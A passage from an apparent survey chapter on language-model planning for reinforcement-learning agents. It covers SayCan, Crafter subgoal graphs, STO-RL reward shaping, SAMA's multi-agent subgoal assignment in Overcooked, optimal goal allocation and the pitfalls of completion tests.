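The first factor comes from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. SayCan uses the probability that PaLM assigns to each description on the list, not text that PaLM generates, so it can never select a skill that the robot lacks. The second factor comes from a value function, a network trained by RL to predict future reward. Since the training reward is 1 for completing the skill and 0 otherwise, the predicted reward can serve as a probability of success. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a failed skill contributes nothing to the task.

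Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The robot can see an apple but no sponge. With invented numbers, and only three skills:

| Skill | Useful? | Will it work? | Score | Useful? (sponge found) | Will it work? (sponge found) | Score (sponge found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.27** | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.85 | **0.68** |
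| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The robot would have tried to pick up a sponge it couldn't see if it had followed only the language model, or the apple if it had followed only the value function. The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real run in which the value function overrode the language model in this way, and the robot looked for the sponge first.

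Ahn and colleagues tried SayCan on 101 instructions and had people judge the results. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, the share of correct sequences in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that tested whether the plan suited the robot's situation, for instance by starting with the job half finished. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly with the value function and 18% without it. On the 15 longest tasks, the value function made a difference of only one task.

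The language model accounted for 65% of SayCan's remaining errors and the value function for 35%. SayCan had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Having the language model write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped.

SayCan's rule depends on skills that the robot has already learned. For an agent that is still learning, a low estimate of success can mean either that a skill is impossible at the moment or just that the agent hasn't practised it. An agent that followed the rule strictly would avoid the subgoals it most needs to practise.

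### Whole plans and next steps

Logeswaran and colleagues' model generates a complete plan before the agent acts, while SayCan selects one skill at a time. The two approaches tend to fail in different ways.

A complete plan is based only on what was visible at the start. If the language model assumes a side table that isn't there, every later step that mentions the table is wrong too. The chance of an error also grows with the number of subgoals. If each of ten subgoals independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance of being right. On the other hand, a program can check a complete plan before the agent acts on it, for example by adding up the materials it uses. One request to the language model may also be enough for the whole task.

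Choosing only the next step lets the system respond to what has just happened, but doesn't guarantee that the steps will complete the task. Most of SayCan's failures on long tasks came from stopping early, such as bringing one of two requested objects and then choosing "done". A step that looks sensible can also use up something that a later step needs.

Choosing one step at a time doesn't ensure that the system detects failure. SayCan adds each skill to the prompt after running it, whether or not it worked. If the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, so the language model will probably give a second attempt a low score. The value function may rule out bringing the sponge to the user, but it can't correct the prompt.

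Ahn and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches without the value function. The language model produced correct plans for 74% of instructions when it wrote the plan freely and each line was then matched to the most similar skill, and for 67% when it scored the listed skills one at a time. Working step by step therefore gave no advantage by itself, and SayCan's lead came from checking each step against the current state. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about either approach in general.

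Many systems draft a whole plan, carry out its first subgoal, and then revise the rest. To revise well, a planner needs information about which subgoals depend on which others.

### Prerequisites of an iron pickaxe

A list puts subgoals in a single order, although some could come earlier or later without harm. A dependency graph records only what each subgoal requires. Requirements can be joined by AND, which means the agent needs all of them, or by OR, which means any one will do. The recipes below come from *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025), which uses a fast reimplementation of Crafter.

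| Subgoal or condition | Type | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Make an iron pickaxe | AND | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron, table nearby, furnace nearby |
| Mine iron | AND | Stone pickaxe, iron within reach |
| Make a stone pickaxe | AND | 1 wood, 1 stone, table nearby |
| Mine coal or stone | AND | Wooden pickaxe, coal or stone within reach |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | AND | 1 wood, table nearby |
| Have a table nearby | OR | Return to an existing table, or spend 2 wood on a new one |
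| Have a furnace nearby | OR | Return to an existing furnace, or spend 1 stone on a new one |
| Collect wood | – | A tree within reach |

According to the graph, an agent that builds one table and one furnace needs five pieces of wood (two for the table and one for each of the three pickaxes), two of stone, one of coal and one of iron. If the iron turns out to be far from the first table, the agent can walk back or build a second table near the iron, which raises the wood needed to seven. The choice at an OR therefore affects how much wood the agent should have gathered earlier.

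The graph also shows which subtasks can be done in any order. Once the agent has made the wooden pickaxe, it can mine coal before or after getting iron. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies* (2018), an early paper on such graphs, calls a subtask eligible when its preconditions hold and the agent has not yet done it. An agent with several eligible subtasks can start with the nearest. The "not yet done" condition needs changing for Crafter, because the agent has to collect wood repeatedly.

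A goal that requires several conditions at once is hard to reach because all of them must be met together. In the 100 games by human experts that Hafner recorded, players made a stone pickaxe in 78%, collected iron in 53%, placed a furnace in 32%, and made an iron pickaxe in only 26%.

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020) describes an agent that infers a graph of subtask dependencies from experience. It learns a decision tree for each subtask's preconditions, turns the trees into logical expressions, and merges these into a graph. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), skills for a Crafter-like game have starting conditions, each linked to the skill that can satisfy it. For example, making iron armour requires three pieces of iron (from "MineIron"), three of coal (from "MineCoal"), and a table and furnace nearby. Fan and colleagues also use a subgoal graph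 to keep plans feasible.

A single wrong edge can make the whole graph useless. *SPRING* (2023), which has a language model play Crafter directly, contains a list of requirements in which collecting wood from a tree takes a wooden pickaxe. Since the pickaxe is made of wood, an agent that starts with nothing and follows this list can never get either one. A program can detect a loop like this, but errors that leave the graph consistent are harder to catch, such as listing one piece of stone where the game requires two.

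### A language model against a hand-written planner

Park and colleagues measured how much a correct graph helps by giving two planners the same controller. The controller, C-Steve-1, is a network that follows short written instructions. It learned by imitating recorded games played by two RL agents that had each trained for ten billion steps. Both planners choose what it should mine, craft or place next, and revise their plans after a subgoal succeeds or fails. One planner is a language model, Qwen3.5-27B. The other is a short program that searches a hand-written graph of Crafter's items for whatever the agent still lacks.

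Each test began with an empty inventory. The agent had 300 steps to make an iron pickaxe or an iron sword, or 500 to collect a diamond. The table gives success rates over 100 episodes.

| Planner | Controller | Iron pickaxe | Iron sword | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final goal only) | C-Steve-1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | C-Steve-1 | 22% | 41% | 7% |
| Hand-written | C-Steve-1 | 44% | 46% | 7% |
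| Hand-written | SPRING | 5% | 7% | 0% |

Success required both a planner and a capable controller. C-Steve-1 almost never succeeded without a planner, and the hand-written planner did little better when SPRING was the controller. With C-Steve-1 as the controller, the hand-written planner succeeded twice as often as the language model on the pickaxe, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The five-point difference on the sword could easily be luck.

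The pickaxe and the sword have the same recipe, so a consistent planner should do about equally well on both. The hand-written planner did, but Qwen3.5-27B did not. The gap was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 26% on the pickaxe and 32% on the sword, and for Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 37% and 31%. The language models' plans may depend on the goal's wording as well as its requirements, although Park and colleagues do not examine this.

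Park and colleagues give one of the language model's plans, for collecting a diamond. It starts correctly, with seven pieces of wood, a table and a wooden pickaxe. The agent is then supposed to mine one piece of stone and use it to build a furnace, which leaves none for the stone pickaxe that comes next. The agent would have to fail to make the pickaxe before the planner could correct the mistake, and such delays matter when the agent has only 300 or 500 steps. Park and colleagues also observe that the language model tends to treat tables and furnaces as portable, which they are in Minecraft but not in Crafter.

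Even with correct plans, the agent failed more than half the time, so planning was not the main obstacle. When Park and colleagues trained the controller without first teaching it general behaviour from the recorded games, success with the hand-written planner fell to 1% on the pickaxe and zero on the other two tasks. The test's 500-step limit was also short, at least for the diamond, since the agents whose games the controller had imitated took a median of 712 steps to get one.

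The comparison favors the hand-written planner because Crafter's rules are short enough for someone to copy into a graph. A language model is more useful when nobody has written the rules down, but its errors are also harder to detect in those cases.

### Ordered stages for recorded data

In the systems above, the agent follows the plan as it acts. A plan can also be used to score past behaviour. In offline RL, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts. If the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell from the recordings which earlier moves were good. *STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to divide the task into ordered stages, then rewards recorded moves that lead from one stage to a later one.

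The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the language model a map of the environment with the start and the goal. Ask for an ordered list of subtasks, and for every location to be assigned to exactly one of them.
2. Look up the stage k of each recorded state, where k runs from 1 at the start to K at the goal.
3. Replace the reward r of every recorded move with r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ = −(t/T) · (1/k). Here t is the number of steps taken, T is the maximum, and γ is a discount factor just below 1.
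4. Train an ordinary offline RL algorithm, IQL, on the altered recordings.

The formula is a form of potential-based shaping, which adds rewards for progress in a way meant to leave the best policy unchanged. With T = 100, γ = 0.99 and t = 10, a move that stays within stage 1 receives −0.009, a move from stage 1 to stage 2 receives +0.046, and a move from stage 2 back to stage 1 receives −0.059. Over a complete successful attempt, the added rewards sum to a total that depends only on the attempt's length, so shorter routes do better whatever stages they pass through.

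Gu and colleagues tested STO-RL on two grid worlds and two mazes, with 1,000 recorded attempts for each. In the grid worlds, where the agent moves one cell at a time, all the methods they compared found the shortest path every time, so STO-RL's only advantage was needing fewer training iterations. The mazes are harder because the agent must move a ball by applying continuous forces. The table shows success rates over 100 trials.

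| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded attempts themselves | 49% | 51% |
| IQL, original reward | 24% | 17% |
| HIQL (learns its own subgoals) | 47% | 38% |
| GC-BC (imitates the recordings, given the same subgoals) | 21% | 58% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

The comparison with IQL is the most informative, because STO-RL is IQL with a different reward. The new reward raised success from 24% to 68% in one maze and from 17% to 55% in the other. GC-BC did slightly better than STO-RL in the medium maze, but the difference was well within chance. STO-RL's attempts there were shorter on average (381 steps versus 407), but the lengths varied widely for both.

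These agents did not have to discover the goal. Gu and colleagues made the maze recordings by mixing random actions with those of an expert that had already learned the maze by RL, and about half of the attempts succeeded. The expert's own practice adds to the total training required. STO-RL shows that a language model's stages can help an agent make better use of such data, but not that they would help an agent find a reward that no recording contains.

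The stages were of mixed quality. One of the grid worlds has four rooms, with two equally good routes from the first to the last. ChatGPT 5.0 put both intermediate rooms in the same stage, which is a good way to show in an ordered list that the agent can go through either one. In the other grid world, it assigned one cell to two subtasks, although the prompt forbade this.

The medium maze caused more serious trouble. The correct route runs from the upper left through the centre to the lower right. A corridor in the upper right also opens off the centre, but it leads nowhere. Gu and colleagues asked four language models for stages and print two of the faulty answers:

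- One answer goes from the left corridor to the centre, then to the upper right, then to the goal. An agent in the centre earns a bonus for stepping into the dead end, because that counts as moving from stage 2 to stage 3. It pays a penalty of about the same size on the way out. The correct route skips stage 3 altogether and earns a larger bonus for going from stage 2 straight to stage 4.
- Another answer puts the dead end second and the centre third, although the agent has to cross the centre to reach the dead end. This looks like the worse plan, but the formula makes it nearly harmless. Turning from the centre into the dead end now counts as going back from stage 3 to stage 2, and earns a penalty.

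ChatGPT 5.0's default answer for this maze also had the dead end as its third stage, so STO-RL achieved its 55% using a faulty plan. Gu and colleagues found that success rates remained competitive whichever of the four models supplied the stages, and they describe the method as robust to such errors. The evidence for this robustness comes from one small maze, where a wrong turn adds only a few cells of travel. They acknowledge that STO-RL cannot correct a bad stage and that each trained policy works for only one task.

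The mazes also make little use of what language models are good at. The prompt contained the full map as a grid of walls and open cells. A standard shortest-path search on that grid would have given every cell's exact distance from the goal, so dead ends would not have been mistaken for progress. Gu and colleagues did not include such a search in their comparison.

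## Dividing subgoals among several agents

A plan for several agents must put subgoals in a workable order, as a plan for one agent does, and also decide which agent pursues which subgoal. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) presents SAMA, a system that uses a language model for both tasks.

### Which moment, and which agent

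In cooperative RL, the agents usually share one reward. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, both chefs receive 20 points when either of them delivers a soup, and nothing before that. Learning from this reward involves working out which earlier moments led to the delivery (temporal credit assignment) and which chef's actions led to it (structural credit assignment).

A second agent also makes the reward harder to find. Each chef has six actions, so the pair has 36 combinations at every step. If reaching the reward takes a sequence of 12 exactly right steps, the average number of random attempts needed rises from about 2.2 billion with one chef to about 4.7 billion billion with two.

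*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a shared reward can mislead agents. Two agents must press two switches to open a door, and both earn a point for each switch, whoever presses it. If one agent learns to press switches first, the other can stand idle and still collect every point. The team still opens the door, but slowly. Li and colleagues point out that agents rewarded only for what they do themselves may instead become selfish.

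The standard remedy is value decomposition. Each agent i learns a value Qᵢ, and the algorithm combines these values into an estimate of the whole team's future reward. One such method, VDN, simply adds them up:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N.

Another method, QMIX, combines the agents' individual value estimates with a learned network. Both methods have little to learn from until the team has earned some reward, and both learned slowly in Lin and colleagues' experiments when rewards were sparse.

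Subgoals can help assign credit both over time and among agents. If chef A's subgoal is to put an onion on the counter, and a program can detect that A has done it, then A earns a reward at that moment and chef B does not.

### How SAMA works

SAMA goes through the following steps:

1. A language model reads the source files of research papers about the game, one paragraph at a time (four papers for Overcooked). It keeps the paragraphs that would help a player, answers fixed questions about the game's objectives and actions, and merges the answers into a manual. Li and colleagues took this technique from SPRING.
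2. A retrieval tool splits the game's source code into functions and classes. The model looks up the relevant ones and translates the current state into a sentence, for example that both pots are cooking and a plate is on the counter.
3. The model extracts from the manual the objects that matter, such as onions, plates and pots. It then builds its goals around these objects.
4. The model names the team's next goal, given the current state.
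5. It splits this goal into exactly as many subgoals as there are agents.
6. It assigns one subgoal to each agent, taking into account where the agents are and what they are doing.
7. Each agent i pursues its subgoal through a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | oᵢ, z, gᵢ), which also takes the manual z as an input.
8. A short program checks each subgoal. If every agent has succeeded, SAMA returns to step 4. Otherwise the language model looks for the mistake and plans again.

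Asking the language model for subgoals throughout training would be slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues trained the policy in advance. The language model generated varied game states, proposed subgoals for them, and wrote a Python function for each subgoal that returns 1 if the agent has reached it and 0 if not. They then trained the policy with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent RL algorithm, using these numbers as the reward.

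SAMA automates much of the work that ELLM's designers did by hand when they wrote its captions, but people still wrote a worked example for the planning prompts and adapted the prompts to each kitchen.

### Two separate kitchens

One Overcooked layout, Forced Coordination, puts the chefs in separate rooms. Chef A's room has the onions and plates, and chef B's room has two pots and the serving counter. The chefs can pass things only across a shared counter. A soup takes three onions, and each chef can carry one at a time. The soup then has to cook, and chef B needs a plate to serve it.

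With no mistakes, SAMA could divide the work on the first soup like this:

| Round | Chef A (left) | Chef B (right) | Points from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an onion on the shared counter | Go to the shared counter and wait | 0 |
| 2 | Bring a second onion | Put the first onion in the pot | 0 |
| 3 | Bring a third onion | Put the second onion in the pot | 0 |
| 4 | Bring a plate | Put the third onion in the pot | 0 |
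| 5 | Bring an onion for the next soup | Fill the plate when the soup is ready | 0 |
| 6 | Bring another onion | Deliver the soup | 20 |

The game rewards the team once in these six rounds, while SAMA checks 12 subgoals.

Li and colleagues' replanning prompt includes an example of a faulty first round. Chef A must bring an onion to the shared counter, and chef B must carry an onion from there to the pot. But the counter is still empty, so chef B cannot start. The prompt has the language model act as an inspector, which first decides whether the choice of subgoals or their assignment is at fault. Here the assignment is fine but the subgoals are wrong. The inspector then redoes the faulty stage, with an instruction not to repeat what has already failed.

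Before the agents try the new plan, SAMA resets the game to the beginning and has them replay all their earlier subgoals up to the point of failure. It allows up to three such attempts. The method depends on being able to reset the game and on the policy and the game behaving exactly the same way each time, so it would not suit a real kitchen.

The Forced Coordination layout is a good test of choosing subgoals but a weak test of assigning them to agents. Only chef A can reach the onions and only chef B can reach the pots, so the walls determine most of the assignment. Subgoals can be divided in more ways in layouts where both chefs can reach everything.

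### Results in Overcooked and MiniRTS

Li and colleagues tested SAMA in five Overcooked layouts, using 400-step games and ten random seeds. SAMA came close to the best existing methods, and beat them in some layouts, using a tenth to a fifth as many training samples. Three methods that learn subgoals without a language model (MASER, LDSA and ROMA) did poorly.

Li and colleagues state that their sample figure excludes what the agents experienced during the resets and replays used for replanning. Yet replanning clearly improved the results, in most cases only when SAMA could try more than once. The saving in samples is therefore smaller than the reported figure, by an amount that depends on what counts as a sample. Several of the strongest competitors were also built to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but this test paired each agent with a partner from its own training.

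The second game, MiniRTS, is a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. Each type of unit beats some types and loses to others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Li and colleagues split one side's units between two agents. The opponent was a simple script that picked two types of unit at random in each game. SAMA's language model generated instructions for what the agents should build in response, and the agents then fought without further instructions.

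SAMA won almost as often as RED, an agent instructed by an oracle, a script that knew the enemy's units and the right counter to each. This is evidence that the language model gave good instructions, but not that it sped up learning, because SAMA started from RED's pretrained policy and then trained as RED did, on the oracle's instructions. The language model replaced the oracle only in the final test, and its prompt described the enemy's army and explained which units beat which. One worked example in the prompt mistakenly calls for four spearmen in addition to an existing three, although the same prompt limits each type of unit to six.

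### What SAMA's results depended on

Li and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace more and more subgoals with random ones | Reward and win rate fall |
| Skip the extraction of objects | Much worse |
| Use GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 | Much worse |
| Let DEPS generate the goals (it plans the whole sequence at the start) | Worse |
| Let Plan4MC generate the goals (it searches a graph of skills each round) | Slightly better |
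| Use reward functions written by people | Slightly better in Overcooked, about the same in MiniRTS |
| Give three worked examples per prompt in place of one | No consistent gain |
| Divide MiniRTS among three agents | Little change |

The first row shows that the agents followed their subgoals, since an agent that ignored them would have done equally well with random ones. Object extraction helped because it kept the range of possible subgoals small. Without it, the policy had to learn from instructions full of irrelevant detail.

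The results for DEPS and Plan4MC fit the earlier evidence that long plans accumulate errors and that a graph of prerequisites helps prevent those errors. The swap affected only the choice of the team's goal, which SAMA's own prompts still divided among the agents.

Li and colleagues call GPT-4 the default in their comparison with GPT-3.5, but name GPT-3.5 in their implementation details. It's therefore unclear which model produced the main results, and this matters because of the gap between the two models.

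None of these tests isolates the assignment step, so they can't show how much SAMA gained from having a language model assign the subgoals. Li and colleagues did not test the right subgoals assigned to the wrong agents, or compare the language model with a simple rule such as sending the nearest agent.

SAMA failed completely on one task, a two-player version of FrozenLake in which each agent has to cross a frozen lake to a target without falling into a hole. DEPS and Plan4MC failed as well. The agents observe only their own and each other's coordinates, and they receive a reward only for reaching a target. A language model can infer from common sense that the agents should avoid holes, but not where the holes are. The agents could only have found a safe route by trying squares and remembering what happened.

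### Completion or permission

SAMA's rewards come from the functions that the language model writes, so a function that tests the wrong thing will train the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues print part of the code for placing an onion in a pot. It does three things:

- If the item is not a valid ingredient, it returns 0.
- If the pot is full, it returns 0.
- Otherwise, it returns 1.

These lines test whether a chef may add an onion, and not whether the chef has added one. Suppose SAMA runs them after each action, with an onion as the item:

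| What the chef did | Onions in the pot afterwards | Code returns | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood still beside an empty pot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Added the second onion | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Added the third onion | 3 (full) | 0 | 1 |

The chef would earn a reward for doing nothing and get none for adding the onion that starts the cooking. The rest of the function may correct this, and the agents did learn to make soup. But Li and colleagues explain that a proper test must compare the number of onions before and after, which they say is why the language model's reward functions did slightly worse than hand-written ones in Overcooked.

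The MiniRTS code is better because it compares the list of units before and after, and returns 1 if a new unit of the right type has appeared. However, the printed lines don't check how many units were requested, so an order for four archers would count as complete after the first. They also don't check which agent trained the unit, so an agent gets credit for its subgoal even when its teammate did the work. A test for several agents also needs to record which agent made the change.

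### Newer ways to reward each agent

One way to catch bad reward code is to train agents on it and see how they perform. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write four reward programs for Overcooked. They trained a new pair of agents on each program, then scored the agents only by the points they earned in the game. The model used the results to write four more programs. A program that rewarded chefs for standing beside an empty pot would lead to few deliveries, so the search would discard it.

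The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a game of 200 steps:

| Layout | Game's own reward | Best of first four programs | Best of next four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

Relative to the starting point, the gains were largest in the two layouts where the chefs depend most on each other's timing. Picking the best of four programs favours lucky training runs, and the reported variation is across repeated games, not repeated training runs. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.15 to 7.65, but it could explain some of the smaller gains. Finding one good reward also required training eight pairs of agents from scratch.

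Urgun and Gungor also measured how evenly each program shared its rewards. For two agents with total extra rewards S₁ and S₂, the imbalance is

Δ = |S₁ − S₂| / ( |S₁| + |S₂| ).

Δ is 0.8 if one chef receives 9 and the other 1, and 0 if they receive equal shares. In Forced Coordination, Δ fell substantially from one generation to the next. This makes sense for a task made up of handovers, since a chef who gets no guidance won't learn its half.

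Lin and colleagues avoid reward code altogether. Their method, LCA, shows a language model a situation before and after an action and asks which is better from one agent's point of view. The model answers separately for each agent, so it can approve of one agent's move and disapprove of the other's at the same moment. A small network then learns a score σᵢ for agent i, and the agent's reward is the change in its score:

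rᵢ = σᵢ(after) − σᵢ(before).

Asking the same question several times makes the reward less sensitive to mistakes. If the model prefers "after" in a fraction p of its answers, training pushes the difference in scores towards ln(p / (1 − p)). Three votes out of four for "after" give a reward of about 1.1 and an even split gives 0, so an uncertain model has little influence on the agent.

The prompt also tells the model to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team. Without this assumption, each agent in the switch task might keep changing its target in response to the other, and neither would reach a switch. With rankings from GPT-4o, agents in this task reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, sooner than any method that used hand-written rewards or value decomposition.

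In a second task, one agent heals victims while the other clears rubble. LCA also worked well here, but the prompt specified which rubble blocked the only passage and which victims the healer should visit first, so people had supplied part of the coordination. Lin and colleagues also tested artificial rankings with randomly inserted errors, and four rankings per question gave much better results than one. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a model that misinterprets a rule may give the same wrong answer every time.

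*QLLM* (2025) keeps value decomposition but has the language model write the code that combines the agents' values, replacing QMIX's learned network. *Language-Guided Multi-Agent Learning in Simulations* (Li, 2025) presents LLM-MARL, which is closer to SAMA. GPT-3.5 gives each agent one subgoal based on a summary of the game, and the policy trains on the game's reward plus a penalty for departing from the subgoals. LLM-MARL won more often than QMIX and MAPPO in football, battle and StarCraft II simulations. However, the penalty formula compares the agent's action with an action from the language model, while the training data contain only the model's subgoals and messages. The method description does not make clear where that action comes from, so the results are hard to interpret.

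When a team fails, the planner may also be at fault. SAMA's inspector therefore checks whether the subgoals or their assignment were wrong. The same problem arises in teams made entirely of language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds that few methods assign credit to the coordinator's decisions, such as whether to bring in another agent.

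### Comparing allocations with the best possible one

Matching n agents to n subgoals is an old problem with an exact solution. Let A_ij be the cost of having agent i pursue subgoal j, and let v_ij be 1 if agent i gets subgoal j and 0 if not. The aim is to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ A_ij · v_ij,

with exactly one subgoal per agent and one agent per subgoal. Here is an example with invented costs, in steps:

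| | Wood | Coal | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

If the agents choose in order, each taking the cheapest subgoal left, agent 1 takes coal, agent 2 takes wood and agent 3 has to get iron. The total is 5 + 1 + 10 = 16. The Hungarian algorithm finds a better answer. It subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row (5, 1 and 2), then does the same for each column (0, 0 and 4):

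| | Wood | Coal | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 0 | **0** |
| Agent 2 | **0** | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | **0** | 4 |

Every complete assignment uses one cell from each row and each column, so the subtractions lower all the totals by the same 12 steps and do not change which assignment is best. An assignment of only zeros is therefore optimal. Here, agent 1 gets iron, agent 2 wood and agent 3 coal, for a total of 12 steps. Agent 1 gets the job that takes it the most steps because switching would add more steps for the other agents than it would save agent 1. Larger tables may need further adjustments, but the amount of computation grows only with n³, while the number of possible assignments grows with n factorial.

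The assignment with the lowest total number of steps isn't always the fastest. When the agents work at the same time, the team finishes when its last agent does, which is after nine steps under this assignment. Giving coal to agent 1, iron to agent 2 and wood to agent 3 raises the total to 15 steps, but the team finishes after six.

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave random cost tables to six language models and compared their answers with the Hungarian algorithm's. Larger models found the best assignment more often and made fewer invalid ones. The invalid answers gave two tasks to one agent, left a task out, or invented a lower cost. The accuracy score counts only answers that match the optimum exactly, so it does not show how close the wrong answers came.

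Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models*, measured the size of the loss. They placed two to six agents and as many goals in 100 random grids with obstacles. Each agent had its own language model, which ranked the goals with the whole team in mind. A fixed rule settled conflicts, and a standard search program then took each agent to its goal by the shortest route. The table shows the average number of steps until every agent had arrived:

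| Who ranks or assigns the goals | Steps |
|---|---|
| Best possible assignment | 13.93 |
| GPT-4.1, with a table of distances | 15.12 |
| GPT-4.1, without the table | 17.67 |
| Nearest goal still available, in order | 17.93 |
| At random | 20.54 |
| LLaVA (a smaller model) | 27.98 |

When given the distances, GPT-4.1 closed about 70% of the gap between the nearest-goal rule and the best assignment. When given only a picture of the grid and every agent's coordinates, it barely beat the rule. It could weigh distances against each other but couldn't work them out from a map. LLaVA did worse than chance, partly because it kept changing the assignments, which sent agents back and forth between goals.

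An ordinary program can use the distance table too. Six agents have only 720 possible assignments, and Ismayilov and colleagues found the best one by checking them all. A language model is therefore the wrong tool for assigning goals when the distances are known. It is more useful for choosing the subgoals and deciding which must come first.

Some newer robot systems can assign subtasks by mathematical optimization. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model issues the subtasks, and a linear program assigns those whose prerequisites are complete. The program minimizes the time robots need to reach and finish their subtasks, treating that time as infinite if a robot lacks the required ability. The system solves the program again each time it runs, so a faster robot can take over a subtask, and a small penalty stops robots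 from swapping for trivial gains. *RobotFleet* (2025) can assign tasks with either a language model or a mathematical program. The program matches each task's requirements to each robot's listed abilities and keeps the heaviest workload as light as possible.

Differences in ability also explain many of the failures when language models assign subgoals. Li, An and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* that some robots may be unable to carry out an order they are given, such as picking up the bread. Another survey, *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), reports a 71% success rate for SMART-LLM, which uses GPT-4 to match tasks to robots' listed skills, compared with 14% for allocation by fixed rules. But when *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) replicated SMART-LLM, SMART-LLM's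 plans were inconsistent and often failed to run. Adding checks and retries at each stage removed these execution failures.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether a planner can discover its workers' abilities for itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned for teams of weaker language models in a cooking game, with no RL involved. It struggled to identify the capable workers, and the teams completed more orders per dollar when the prompt included each worker's past success rate. RL agents' past success rates would go out of date as the agents learned, so an allocator would need updated estimates of each policy's abilities.

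## Training a policy to pursue subgoals

Once an agent has a subgoal such as "pick up the key", an ordinary RL algorithm has to train a policy to reach it. This requires encoding the phrase for a neural network and defining a reward that depends on the subgoal. A badly designed reward can teach the agent to collect bonuses without ever finishing the task.

### Turning a phrase into an input

The simplest method is to give the policy a sentence embedding of the subgoal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a small pretrained language model to turn each subgoal into a vector of 384 numbers. The policy network joins this vector to its encoding of the observation and uses the result to choose an action. The policy learns to use the embedding during training because different subgoals bring rewards for different behaviour.

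Similar phrases get similar embeddings, so practice on one subgoal can carry over to another. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* tests this with PRM4RL, a system for simulated robot arms that phrases every subgoal as a verb and a noun, such as "grasp object". A policy that had learned to open a tap attempted three tasks it had never practised, such as closing a drawer. Every method did worse on the new tasks, but PRM4RL's performance fell the least. Without the embeddings, its performance fell much more.

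With a reward written by experts, a policy that received the embeddings did about as well as one that did not, and sometimes slightly worse. A likely reason is that the experts' reward did not depend on the subgoal's wording, so the policy had little to gain from the extra input.

An embedding of "collect coal" also contains nothing about where the coal is. Attention can supply this link. Each cell i of the map gets a list of numbers kᵢ that describes its contents, and the word gets a list q of the same length. The network compares them and gives each cell a weight:

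wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ).

If the scores q · k were 3 for a coal cell, 1 for an iron cell and 0 for a tree, the weights would be 84%, 11% and 4%. The policy receives the weighted average of what the cells contain, including their positions, so most of its information would come from the coal cell. If the coal is somewhere else in the next episode, the weight moves with it, so the policy doesn't have to learn the new location from scratch.

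Averaging positions can mislead the policy when there are two matches. If one piece of coal is four cells east of the agent and another is four cells west, the average position is the agent's own. Giving the policy the weights as an extra layer of the map avoids this problem.

### Deciding that a subgoal is done

A completion test can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards the agent for a subgoal it has not reached, and a false negative withholds the reward for a subgoal it has reached. The table gives an example of each for five common tests. The unmatched event and the SAMA code are real cases, and the others are invented.

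| Completion test | False positive, and what the agent learns | False negative, and what the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment event:** a program matches the subgoal's wording to events the game reports | "Go to the door with the key" matches the event for reaching the door. The agent learns to arrive without the key. | "Move down to reach the wall" matches no event. The agent learns nothing from the subgoal and never gets the next one. |
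| **Rule on state changes:** "defeat the zombie" is done when one fewer zombie is in view | The agent walks away until the zombie is out of view. It learns to flee. | A second zombie appears as the first one dies. The agent learns that fighting near other zombies doesn't pay. |
| **Generated code:** a language model writes the check | The printed part of SAMA's code returns 1 for a chef who has added nothing to the pot. The chef learns to stand beside it. | The code looks for "log" in an inventory that lists "wood". The agent learns that chopping trees earns nothing. |
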